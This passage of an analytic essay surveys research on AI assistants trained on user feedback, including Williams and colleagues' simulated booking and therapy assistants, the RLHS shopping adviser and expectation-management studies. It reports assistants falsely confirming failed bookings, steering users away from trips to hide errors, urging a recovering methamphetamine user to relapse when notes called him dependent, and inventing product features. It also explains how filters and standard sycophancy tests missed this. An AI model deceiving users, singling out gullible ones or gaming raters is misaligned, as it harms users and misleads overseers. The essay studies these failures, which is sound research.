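It often claimed that the booking had succeeded, which raises the rating through *b*. At other times it acted as if it had not yet tried to book and asked for more details, so that the user rated the message before learning that the booking had failed. It also learned to raise doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user was sure about going to New York in this weather. That reply affects *w*, because a user who decides to stay at home no longer cares that the booking failed.

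A user who gets a false booking confirmation will find out at the airport, so a hindsight rating, given after the user has seen the consequences, would probably reflect the error. But a user who has changed their mind about the trip never goes to the airport, and might still give the assistant a good rating a week later.

The evidence for this second behaviour has some gaps. A judge model graded how hard the assistant tried to dissuade the user, and it counted a reply as a mild case if the assistant brought up alternatives without disclosing the error. These grades measure only the attempt, so the simulated user may have wanted the trip as much as before. The scripted error message also ended with an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error. The researchers presumably meant this to prevent invented bookings, but it may have made discouraging replies easier to find during training.

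Williams and colleagues also asked the assistant to write out its reasoning before replying to a user who wanted to fly to Bali. In the original model's reasoning, the plan was to apologise for the failed flight search. After training, the plan was to praise the beaches and offer general travel information, on the grounds that mentioning the error would not help. In the therapy setting, the written reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers are cautious about treating this reasoning as evidence of intent, because it may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply.

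Even an assistant trained only on action advice, and never on booking, consistently claimed that failed bookings had gone through.

### When only 2% of users are gameable

In all of these runs, every user was gameable, meaning that harmful replies could lead them to give positive feedback. This is a reasonable assumption for the booking assistant, since no user can see the tool. It's much less plausible in therapy talk, where many people would rate a hard truth above encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues reran that setting with a mix of gameable and non-gameable users. They told the rating model that gameable users wanted the chatbot to approve of the habit and that the others wanted it to advise against the habit. The chatbot could also read notes about each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

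Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while treating the rest properly. In an example from a run where 10% were gameable, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small dose would get him through the week. The assistant told him to take it when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but suggested exercise and meditation when they described him as willing to examine his addiction.

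A little algebra shows why such a small share is enough. Suppose a harmful reply gains *g* points with a gameable user and loses *l* points with anyone else. If the assistant cannot tell them apart, and a share *p* of users is gameable, the reply pays only when

*p* · *g* > (1 − *p*) · *l*

At *p* = 0.02, the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. But if something in the conversation reveals which users are gameable, the harmful reply earns more approval from those users whenever *g* is positive, however few they are. Their small share then mainly limits how many examples the assistant can learn from.

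An obvious objection is that notes calling a user gullible give the answer away. Williams and colleagues tried other cues, with half the users gameable:

- When the only difference in the notes was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, the assistant learned to target red faster than it had learned to target gullibility. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful.
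- When there were no notes and the opening messages gave only faint hints, the assistant struggled to tell users apart in one turn but had no trouble with two.
- When both groups had identical openings, it had to learn from the user's answers during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

So the result doesn't depend on a label. The last two cases are also relevant to long jobs, because the assistant learned something useful about its rater from just one extra exchange.

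### Safety data and filters

Developers who use this kind of feedback could try to keep the assistant safe by continuing its safety training at the same time. Williams and colleagues mixed examples from two public safety datasets into every round, but this had little effect, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

Filtering worked somewhat better. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed those in which the assistant had behaved harmfully, regardless of the user's rating. The researchers tried a general instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the removed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Each version helped in some settings, but none was best in all of them.

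A filter can replace one problem with another, as it did with the booking assistant. The filter had access to the failed tool call, and its instructions named hiding an error as an example of deception. The assistant no longer learned to claim success, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. In the Bali example, its written plan was now to suggest other dates or destinations. Such a message could be ordinary travel advice, and a remark about the weather, unlike a false confirmation, doesn't contradict the record of the tool call. The filter made it harder for the assistant to raise its rating through *b*, but the assistant could still raise it through *w*.

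For therapy talk and political questions, the conversations that passed the filter were much milder than average, but training on them still led the assistant to produce harmful replies that the filter would have removed. Apparently the assistant learned which kinds of borderline replies were rated higher and went further in that direction. If this holds generally, removing every clearly harmful example from the training data is not enough to prevent harmful behavior, because the ratings of the remaining examples can still favor it.

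### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues then ran their trained models through existing tests for sycophancy and toxic language. One test adds the user's own guess to quiz questions to see whether the model's accuracy changes. In another, the user asks for feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics, with or without a remark such as "I wrote this". In the toxicity test, the model finishes 400 sentences, 25 times each.

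The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy assistant trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety data improved scores on these tests without making the therapy assistant less harmful to users, so a developer could be falsely reassured.

The quiz questions in these tests lack the cues that set off the behaviour, such as notes about a dependent patient or a failed tool call. Williams and colleagues recommend checking what a model does in the situations it was trained on, which outsiders usually cannot do. Even in those situations, GPT-4o-mini recognised the blatant cases in therapy talk and politics much better than the subtle ones in booking and action advice. The corresponding check for the database agent would have to cover long jobs that end in a rating, since short questions involve no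 rater for it to influence.

### Are the users realistic?

The main objection to the experiment is that no real users took part. Williams and colleagues reply that repeatedly deploying a model and retraining it on people's reactions would be very costly, and unethical in settings like addiction. They point to a concurrent experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which found similar effects with human annotators in less sensitive tasks. They also argue that users should be easier to game than annotators, because an assistant usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it.

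They concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. Booking tools do not fail every time, and people who start smoking do not reliably rate their next conversation higher. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge from plausible situations, not to estimate how common it is. It could emerge even if only a few real users gave this kind of feedback, because the assistant can single them out.

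This is a good defence of the therapy result. It is weaker for the booking assistant, because the researchers decided in advance that users dislike errors and wrote that into the rating model's instructions. A real customer might rate "the system is down, please try again in an hour" quite well and a vague answer about the weather badly. The experiment shows that an assistant can learn to hide an error or discourage a purchase when ratings reward it. It shows that real people's ratings reward this behaviour only if simulated users rate as people do.

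### How simulated users rate

Later studies have compared simulated users with people directly. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), 146 people and a set of simulated users planned trips, meals, gifts and courses of study with AI assistants. The simulated users were much easier to please. They gave positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25% for people, who mostly gave no feedback. They promised to follow the advice in 96% of conversations, compared with 14% for people. They also rated the advice as more practical, averaging 1.997 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.57 for people. The two groups did not always talk to the same assistants, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

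In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept the agent and the tasks fixed while 451 people and 31 simulators played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the people, its overall score was higher by 18% of the rating scale. It was slightly stricter than they were about whether the task had succeeded, so its generosity was mostly about the experience. The simulated customers also tended to change course politely where people complained ("This is ridiculous"). For the booking assistant, this difference matters more than general generosity, because raising every rating by two points would leave the same conversations in the best and worst sixteenths and so wouldn't change the training. The training would change only if simulated users differed from people in how much worse they rate an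 honest error message than an evasive one, and neither comparison measured that.

Simulated and real users both seem to prefer flattering chatbots. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots and ranked them, and GPT-4o did the same while playing each of those people. Both the people and their simulated versions were more likely to rank more sycophantic chatbots first, to about the same degree. Two of the chatbots had also been trained on real people's preferences, which had made them more sycophantic. Of these studies, *PRISM-X* gives the best support for the therapy and politics results, although the sycophancy it measured was far milder than encouraging someone to take methamphetamine.

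The simulated users predicted average preferences well, putting the four chatbots in the same overall order as people did, but they predicted individual preferences poorly. A simulated user that held its own conversations picked the same favourite as its human counterpart only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users also ranked whichever chatbot came first in their instructions as the best in 45% of trials, and whichever came last in 7%.

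Poor prediction of individuals is a particular problem for the 2% result, which is about differences between raters. Williams and colleagues created those differences by giving the rating model two sets of instructions, so the gameable users were all gameable in the same way. Real people who respond to flattery or pressure may have less in common and be harder to identify. Simulators can also misrepresent some groups more than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared how often an agent completed retail tasks for simulated customers and for real ones. The two success rates differed by an average of 20 percentage points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 12 for speakers of Standard American English. Replacing one simulator with another changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points.

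An agent can also learn the quirks of one simulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents trained with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user's replies varied little, the agent's training reward stayed high while its real ability declined. This became clear when a different model played the user. More varied replies led to lower training rewards but better performance after the change of model. Some of what the booking assistant learned could likewise work only on Llama-3-8B. Its basic strategies seem more likely to carry over to people, who can't see a failed tool call either.

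### Longer conversations and later experiments

Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly beyond what one or two steps had produced. They blame the training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. Another possible explanation is that a single message in these settings can already win most of the available rating, by claiming success or approving of a drug, which leaves slower strategies little to add. The database job is different because lowering a client's expectations or changing the client's mind about a sales report takes time. We therefore can't tell from the ten-step trials whether longer jobs make the problem worse.

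Kirk and colleagues found that people and chatbots reinforced each other's sycophancy from turn to turn. When a person became more flattering or agreeable, the chatbot's next message was more sycophantic, but when a simulated user did so, it was less sycophantic. Long training runs with simulated users could therefore fail to reproduce an escalation that happens with people. The effects were small, and the conversations typically had about five turns.

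Later experiments have found similar trade-offs with other kinds of approval. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%, while a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. Deception and disinformation increased even though the models had explicit instructions to be truthful. These audiences responded to advertising and campaign messages, so the results are stronger evidence about persuasion in general than about an agent whose client will rate its work.

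*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) comes closer to a replication, with its own action-advice and political settings. It concludes that safety training can make the harmful behaviour better or worse depending on how the setting is designed, including how gameable the users appear. In the action-advice setting, a judge model scored how much each message seemed to seek validation, and Claude Sonnet rewrote messages so that the user sounded more decided and less open to advice. In the political setting, it made liberal and socialist users more entrenched and conservative and alt-right users more open-minded. These edits vary a cue that Williams and colleagues had mostly fixed in advance, although the users are still simulated.

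## A shopping adviser rated before and after the purchase

An obvious remedy for false booking confirmations is to ask for the rating later, when the traveller knows whether the booking went through. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, analyses what a later rating would change and tests the idea on a chatbot that helps people choose products. The chatbot raises its rating by making customers expect too much, unlike the database agent, which raised its rating by making the client expect too little.

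### The forecast inside a rating

A customer who rates a shopping adviser right after a conversation about televisions has not yet used the television. The customer can judge whether the adviser was clear and polite, but whether the advice was good depends on how well the television works for them. The rating therefore has to include a prediction of how the purchase will turn out, and most of what the customer knows about that comes from the adviser. Training the adviser to get high ratings also rewards it for making customers more optimistic about the purchase.

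The paper states this with two formulas. Let *s* be the state of the world after the conversation, including what each television can really do. Let *z* be the customer's internal state at that point, which covers beliefs and possibly mood and attention, and let φ be the customer's preferences. *EU*(*s*, *z*; φ) is the total benefit the customer can expect over the next *N* steps if the world is in state *s* and the customer acts as a person in state *z* would. Then

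Foresight value = Σ *b*(*s* | *z*) · *EU*(*s*, *z*; φ)

Hindsight value = Σ *P*(*s* | *m*) · *EU*(*s*, *z*; φ)

Both sums run over the possible states *s*. In the first, *b* is the probability the customer gives to each state. In the second, *P* is the probability given by a world model, a system that uses its own information *m* to predict what will happen. The adviser's words change *z* and therefore *b*, but they don't change *P* as long as the developers leave the conversation out of *m*.

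The customer's state *z* still appears in the second formula, inside *EU*, because the customer's beliefs determine what they buy. The adviser can therefore raise its score by talking, but only by leading the customer to a purchase that the world model predicts will turn out better.

A made-up example shows why the world model doesn't have to be accurate. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Set C has it but is expensive, so buying it is worth 0.6. Set B is cheap, and is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. The true chance that it does is 10%. An honest adviser sells set C and scores 0.6. A dishonest adviser makes the customer 90% sure that set B has 8K and sells that one, so the customer expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Under foresight value, the dishonest adviser scores higher. Under hindsight value with an accurate world model, selling set B scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Even with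 an inaccurate world model, selling set C scores higher as long as the model puts the chance that set B has 8K below 80%.

If the world model wrongly puts the chance at 40%, selling set B scores −0.2, still below set C's 0.6. The adviser can't raise that estimate by praising the set more warmly, because the praise is not part of the world model's input. But if the world model put the chance above 80%, set B would score higher than set C, and training would reward the adviser for selling it. Independence removes the reward for distorting a prediction, but an adviser can still learn which products the world model overrates.

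### Training the adviser

Each conversation in the marketplace concerns three products of one kind, such as televisions or dishwashers. A table lists each product's price and eight features but leaves the details of some features unspecified. The adviser can see the whole table, while the customer sees at most the prices and must ask the adviser about everything else. The customer, who has one absolute requirement, then buys one of the products or nothing.

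Liang and colleagues measured how well the customer did with a number they call true utility:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the customer buys something that fails the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any product that meets the requirement, divided by the price paid

In one test case, two 8K televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the other scores 1,438 / 1,860, or 0.77.

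The advisers were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and predicted the outcomes. It also supplied the feedback by comparing conversations with two stores and choosing the more satisfying one. In ordinary training it chose based on the conversations alone, while in hindsight training it first saw a simulated outcome, usually just how the purchased product had turned out.

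Under ordinary training, satisfaction rose while utility fell. Llama-2-7B reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a utility of −0.71. Only a failed purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought a product without the feature they needed. With hindsight training, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. When Llama-2-7B replaced the larger model as the world model, its outcomes were less accurate, but utility was still 0.12. Restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed the same pattern.

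The rating instructions reserved the lowest satisfaction score for a chatbot that gave "misleading or incorrect information". The simulated customer still gave the misleading adviser nearly full marks, because nothing in the conversation exposed the false claims. Telling raters to consider accuracy does little when they have no way to check whether the claims are true.

Training could have made the adviser worse at reading the table, or just less inclined to report what was in it. A follow-up by largely the same group, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, supports the second explanation. The researchers varied what the table said about the cheapest product and recorded how often the adviser claimed that it had the feature the customer wanted:

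| What the table said about the feature | False or unfounded claims before training | After training on immediate satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

They also asked the model the question in multiple-choice form and treated the probability of its answer as its belief. The link between these beliefs and the adviser's claims weakened considerably, and the researchers conclude that the model had mostly stopped reporting the truth rather than become less able to identify it.

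*Machine Bullshit* also counted statements that are literally true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. These became much more common and more harmful after training. The associated drop in customer utility grew from 0.49 to 0.89, more than for unsupported claims. A filter for false sentences would miss such statements, but a hindsight rating can catch them because it depends on how the purchase turned out.

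### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B as shopping advisers with 200 people recruited online in the United States. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios, and in each scenario half of the people got one adviser and half got the other. They could ask about the required feature, ask about the price or decide whether to buy. After deciding, they rated the adviser from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the adviser again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

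| | Ordinary feedback training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

On average, the first adviser's customers did worse than if they had all bought nothing, which would have scored 0. This did not show in their immediate ratings, which differed from those of the second adviser's customers by only 0.05, well within chance for groups of this size. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with utility only for the second adviser, presumably because customers it had informed correctly could predict how satisfied they would be.

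The immediate ratings also qualify the paper's central claim. These shoppers failed to penalize false claims, but if false optimism raised their ratings much, the first adviser should have scored clearly higher than the second, and it didn't. The adviser had learned to make such claims from the simulated customer's feedback. Both advisers had finished training before people rated them, so the comparison cannot show what the adviser would have learned from people's ratings. During training, people might well have rated a false yes above an honest "none of these has it."

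The researchers checked the simulated customer by having 30 people judge each of ten pairs of conversations. It agreed with the majority on all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is better agreement than the studies of simulated users by Wang and Zhou and their colleagues would suggest, but ten pairs is a small sample. A simulator that agreed with the majority on three-quarters of all pairs would match it on all ten about 6% of the time.

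### An easy case for hindsight

The study favours hindsight in several ways. The adviser's replies were written in advance, so shoppers could not question a doubtful answer, and everyone in a scenario shopped for the same thing. The very small p-values (about 4 in 100 million for utility) are therefore better evidence about shoppers than about how the advisers would do with other products, though the advantage of hindsight training appeared consistently across the ten scenarios. Half of the participants finished in under five minutes, spent no money of their own and could return a product for free. Both advisers were small models, and the study doesn't show whether a stronger one would find subtler ways to please a rater who knows the outcome.

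The requirement was also a yes-or-no fact, which the researchers revealed, but after a database move someone first has to find the damaged record. Simulating the outcome would also require information about that damage. If the world model predicted the client's next month from the agent's final report, the agent would again be shaping the prediction, and the method works only if the prediction is independent of the agent.

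Even after seeing the outcome of a purchase, a rater could miss a false claim about the other products. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. A hindsight-trained adviser told the customer that the $950 model was the only option that met the requirement. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, but nothing in the outcome would have revealed the cheaper model. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, although the adviser's claim was also plainly false. They attribute it to showing the rater only what happened with the purchased item. Customers who bought nothing learned nothing further, so a false claim that no product was suitable would also have gone uncorrected.

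Slow outcomes raise the question of how long the rater should wait. The paper proves that a longer wait brings the feedback closer to an ideal judgement of everything that follows. For two courses of events, the error in the difference between their values is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ) / (1 − γ)

where *r*ₘₐₓ and *r*ₘᵢₙ are the best and worst possible values of a single step, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, says how much less each later step counts. With γ = 0.9 and steps worth between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 for a rater who sees no later steps, about 3.1 for one who sees ten and 0.13 for one who sees forty. Ordinary feedback is the case *N* = 0. The guarantee covers a rater who really sees those steps, or sees them accurately simulated. Simulating one purchase is fairly easy. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not be enough for processes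 with many stages.

### Hindsight and changed preferences

The proof also depends on Liang and colleagues' assumption that the conversation can change *z* but not φ. This held in the marketplace because the researchers assigned each customer a requirement and kept it fixed.

Suppose instead that the adviser persuades the customer that 8K is pointless because so few films use it. The customer buys a cheap 4K television. A week later someone points out that it doesn't have 8K, and the customer, who no longer wants 8K, gives the adviser a 5. Hindsight doesn't change the rating because the customer had predicted the outcome correctly. In terms of *R* = *f*(*o*, *b*, *e*, *w*), the later rating corrects *b*, but *w* is still whatever the adviser made it. This is the final-reward objective with a later end date. Similarly, the client whom the database agent persuaded to want dashboards would still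 give an 8.5 a month after delivery. Hindsight may not help with lowered expectations either, because a customer who expected a poor picture may be pleasantly surprised by an average one.

Later experience can undo a new preference if that preference rests on a false claim about the product. If the adviser had said that 4K and 8K look identical, seeing a friend's 8K set might change the customer's mind back. Preferences that don't depend on any such claim are harder to undo this way.

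The persuasion would have shown up in the true utility, which is −1 because it scores the 4K television against the customer's original requirement. Developers could do something similar by recording what customers want before the conversation and judging the outcome by that record. But this is the initial-reward objective, so it would also count the purchase as a failure if the customer really had learned something useful about screen resolution.

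Ratings by Claude's users show a similar split between regretted actions and unnoticed influence. *Who's in Charge?* analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Where users had acted on the assistant's words and regretted it, for instance after sending a former partner a message it had drafted, thumbs-up were much rarer than average. This is partly because the researchers used expressed regret as one of the signs for finding these cases. Where users had adopted false beliefs with the assistant's help, thumbs-up were more common than average, and most of those who had acted on such beliefs still held them. Users don't gain hindsight just by waiting if nobody tells them what went wrong. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found no case in which the assistant had demonstrably distorted someone's values, but they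 could detect such a case only if the user noticed the distortion and said so in the same conversation.

### Outcomes that take weeks

Researchers can ask people again after real consequences, but this is slow and the answers are hard to interpret. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice. Those who followed it rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who did not. But the gap was just as large in the hobby group, and the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over the hobby conversations.

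If the later ratings had served as rewards, the advice would have been rewarded for an effect that a chat about hobbies produced equally well. People who follow advice may be more willing to change, or may want to report that it helped. Luettgau and colleagues could tell that the hobby chats had the same effect because they had a control group, which a rating of a single job lacks. The delay did remove one misleading signal, though. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

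*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to serve users' well-being, points out that developers rarely measure long-term outcomes and have trouble turning them into frequent training signals, whereas preferences from a single session are easy to collect. After withdrawing an update that had made its model too agreeable, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment", but it gave no method or results. It also said that it pays attention to whether users come back, which they may do because the help was good or because they have become dependent on it.

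Some recent systems use the word "hindsight" for feedback that comes much sooner. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a judge model looks at what came right after an agent's message, either the user's reply or a tool's output, and extracts a hint about how the message could have been better. Unlike a tool's error message, the user's reply depends on how persuasive the agent was. A customer who has just heard that the cheap television has 8K will probably answer "great, I'll take it".

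Recommender systems often use early behaviour to estimate outcomes that take longer to appear. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, estimates long-term value from what users do soon after a recommendation, such as saving more images or coming back. One of its rewards favours items that help users engage with content outside their established interests, because the company found that retention depends partly on users taking up new ones. This rewards the system for changing what users want. They may well be glad of a new hobby, but a later rating could not detect that change either.

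## Low expectations and displays of effort

The shopping adviser gained by raising expectations and the database agent by lowering them, but a single rater would not normally reward both tactics for the same work. Whether a high or low forecast helps the agent depends on how people combine what they expected with what they got, and psychologists have two rival accounts of how people do this.

### Contrast and assimilation

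Let *q* be the rating that the work would get if nobody had made a forecast, and let *e* be the rating that the person expects to give. Under contrast, people react to the gap between the two, as in the earlier formula for the database job:

rating = *q* + 0.5(*q* − *e*)

Under assimilation, the expectation colours how people see the result and pulls their judgement towards it:

rating = 0.7*q* + 0.3*e*

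With made-up weights like these, work of quality 7 gets the following ratings:

| Expected rating | Contrast | Assimilation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 6.4 |

The assimilation formula equals *q* − 0.3(*q* − *e*), so both accounts have the form *q* + *k*(*q* − *e*), with *k* = 0.5 for contrast and −0.3 for assimilation. The agent gains by predicting too little if *k* is positive and too much if *k* is negative. With an accurate forecast it gets 7 under either account, and unless *k* is zero, it would get more with some inaccurate forecast.

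Raters may also differ in how they respond to forecasts. If half contrast and half assimilate, the average *k* is 0.1, and a forecast two points too low gains only 0.2 points on average. An agent that can tell the two groups apart can forecast two points too low for the first and two points too high for the second. It gains 1 point with the first group and 0.6 with the second, for an average of 0.8, four times as much. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to sort its users in much the same way.

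### Experiments on expectations

Contrast has a long history in marketing research. The marketing scholar Richard Oliver's *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980) explains satisfaction by two things, the expectation itself and its "disconfirmation", meaning how far the result beats the expectation or falls short of it. A two-stage field study of people who did and did not get a flu vaccination supported the model. In a later laboratory experiment, *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation* found that perceived performance also affects satisfaction directly. With all three terms,

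satisfaction = *a* · *q* + *b* · *e* + *c* · (*q* − *e*)

In this version, one person can assimilate and contrast at once. Raising the expectation *e* by one point raises the rating by *b* through assimilation and lowers it by *c* through contrast, so a low forecast helps only if *c* is larger than *b*. Performance also affects the rating directly, which limits how much a low forecast can help bad work. TheorizeIt's reference entry *Expectation confirmation theory* similarly says that people who expect something bad and get it are unlikely to be satisfied.

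A pleasant surprise can affect judgement for hours. In *Reference Dependence and Attribution Bias*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) had people work on either an easier or a more onerous version of a task. Some knew in advance which version they would get, while others were assigned one by chance. Hours later, people who had got the easier version by chance were more willing to do the same task again than those who had known it was coming, and people who had got the harder version by chance were less willing. The researchers conclude that people mistake their elation or disappointment for a quality of the task itself. If clients do the same with an agent's work, waiting until the next morning to ask for a rating would not remove the advantage an agent gains by predicting a poor result. But the participants were judging a task they had done themselves, and clients may react differently to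 someone else's work.

Other experiments favour assimilation. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) cites one in which Eeva Raita and Antti Oulasvirta used either positive or negative reviews to set people's expectations of a product. People who had read positive reviews gave it higher usability ratings. An agent with raters like these would do better to raise their expectations.

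Kocielnik and colleagues tested expectations of an AI product by building a mock email program with an assistant that highlighted meeting requests. People expected such an assistant to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to make sure it would disappoint. They tried three ways of preparing people for this: a gauge showing the 50% figure, example sentences with the assistant's decisions, and a slider for making it highlight more or fewer requests.

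In a first study with 116 people, those who saw the gauge still expected an accuracy of about 68%, compared with 79% for those who didn't. The people who saw it had expected 77% beforehand, so simply being shown the true figure moved them only about a third of the way towards it. The client in the database job might likewise discount what the agent says about downtime. If so, an agent that wanted the client to expect a 5 would have to predict something worse.

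In a second study, 325 people handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Both versions were right on ten of them, but one mostly missed real requests while the other mostly highlighted sentences that were not requests. People thought the version that missed requests was less accurate (58% against 71%), possibly because ignoring a wrong highlight takes less work than scheduling a meeting by hand. Preparation helped only with the version that missed requests, raising satisfaction from 3.86 to 4.43 on a seven-point scale and a combined measure of acceptance, which included willingness to use the assistant again, from 4.56 to 5.23. With the other version, prepared users were slightly less satisfied than unprepared ones (5.52 against 5.85), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

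This is weak support for contrast. The figures for prepared users pool all three techniques, and a slider gives people a sense of control as well as lowering their expectations. Only the gauge works like a forecast. Among the 16 people who saw only the gauge before using the less popular version, acceptance fell by 0.29 points after use, compared with 0.81 for unprepared people, and the difference was only weakly significant. The gauge was also accurate, so the experiment tested honest preparation for poor work, whereas the database agent makes a false forecast about fairly good work. When people found the assistant about as good as they had expected, preparing them for errors had no benefit.

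Contrast and assimilation may apply to different parts of the same job. People can compare a result with a forecast when they see the result clearly, and may rely on the forecast when they don't. If so, the database agent would get the best rating by being pessimistic about the downtime, which the client can measure, and optimistic about the quality of the migration scripts, which the client will never read. This is a conjecture, but it would explain how false optimism could raise the shopping adviser's rating and false pessimism could raise the database agent's.

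### A poor start and a steady finish

An agent's early work also creates expectations. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, analysed about 2,100 conversations with an AI assistant, averaging 8.7 turns, that users had rated for satisfaction on a five-point scale. They converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and ignored the wording itself. They used the distance between the user's first message and the assistant's first reply as a sign of how well the conversation had started, and the average distance between consecutive turns as a measure of how unstable it was.

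Satisfaction was lowest when a conversation started well and then became unstable, which Gooding and Grefenstette call the "Broken Promise" effect. In one of their examples, the assistant correctly names the television show a user is watching, but then gets the episode wrong and cannot find the right one. The user changes the subject and soon leaves. Satisfaction was highest when a conversation started poorly and then became very stable.

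Contrast would produce this pattern if the first reply set users' expectations and they judged the rest of the conversation against them. But nobody assigned conversations to good or bad starts, so the data show only a correlation. Users often change the subject because a conversation is already going badly, in which case their dissatisfaction causes the instability. People might also give more weight to what happened last.

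Distance between embeddings is also a rough measure of quality. An opening reply that asks the user a useful question, or answers a casual greeting in detail, can be good even if its meaning is far from that of the first message. The extremes of the fitted pattern may also rest on few conversations. For another pair of measures, the statistical model estimated a gap of 12 points between the best and worst combinations, although ratings on a five-point scale can differ by at most 4.

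Gooding and Grefenstette propose using such measures as a reward. They trained a model on the measures alone and gave it pairs of conversations that the same user had rated differently. It picked the better-rated one 68% of the time, about as often as a language model that read the full transcripts (70%). Combining the two raised this to 80%. They ran these tests on recorded conversations and did not train an agent on the reward, so they have not shown that an agent would learn to start badly.

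This is an inference, but if the reward model has learned that a weak start and a steady finish predict high satisfaction, an agent could raise its score by making its first reply worse, which is much easier than making the rest better. The measures leave out the content, so they cannot distinguish a real early mistake from a staged one. The first reply could not be too far off the point, though, because users tolerated a slight miss but became less satisfied beyond a certain distance. In the database job, an alarming report on the first morning followed by two quiet days would roughly fit this pattern.

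### Visible work

An agent can raise its rating by making its work look hard, even if the client's expectations stay the same. This extra credit is the term *d* in the earlier formula for the client's rating. Buell and Norton measured this kind of credit in *The Labor Illusion* (2011), using five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites.

In the first, 266 people searched for the same flight and got the same list of results, either at once or after a wait of 10 to 60 seconds. During the wait, some saw only a progress bar. Others also saw which sites the service was searching and the fares it had found so far. On a seven-point scale of perceived value, the average was 5.36 among people who saw the search and 4.96 among those who saw only the progress bar.

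Some people even preferred to wait. In a second experiment, 118 people used two competing sites, one instant and one slow, and chose between them. When the slow site showed its search, 62% chose it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% chose it after 30 seconds and 23% after a minute.

People who see the work do learn that the service searches many sites. To test whether this information explained the effect, Buell and Norton showed one group a list of about 100 sites before a 30-second wait with only a progress bar. On average, this group thought the service had searched 53 sites, while people who watched the search thought it had searched 28. But the group that saw the list valued the service less, rating it 4.49, compared with 5.13 among people who watched the search and 3.82 among people who saw neither. The researchers' statistical analysis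 suggests that watching the search made people feel that the site was working hard for them, and that the resulting gratitude raised their ratings.

The amount of work mattered little. In the fourth experiment, the service searched either 3 sites or 36. People noticed the difference, but searching more sites did not significantly raise perceived value. Showing the search raised perceived value from 4.46 to 4.89. Showing the search also raised satisfaction, but among people who saw a search of only three sites, that gain was small and could have been chance.

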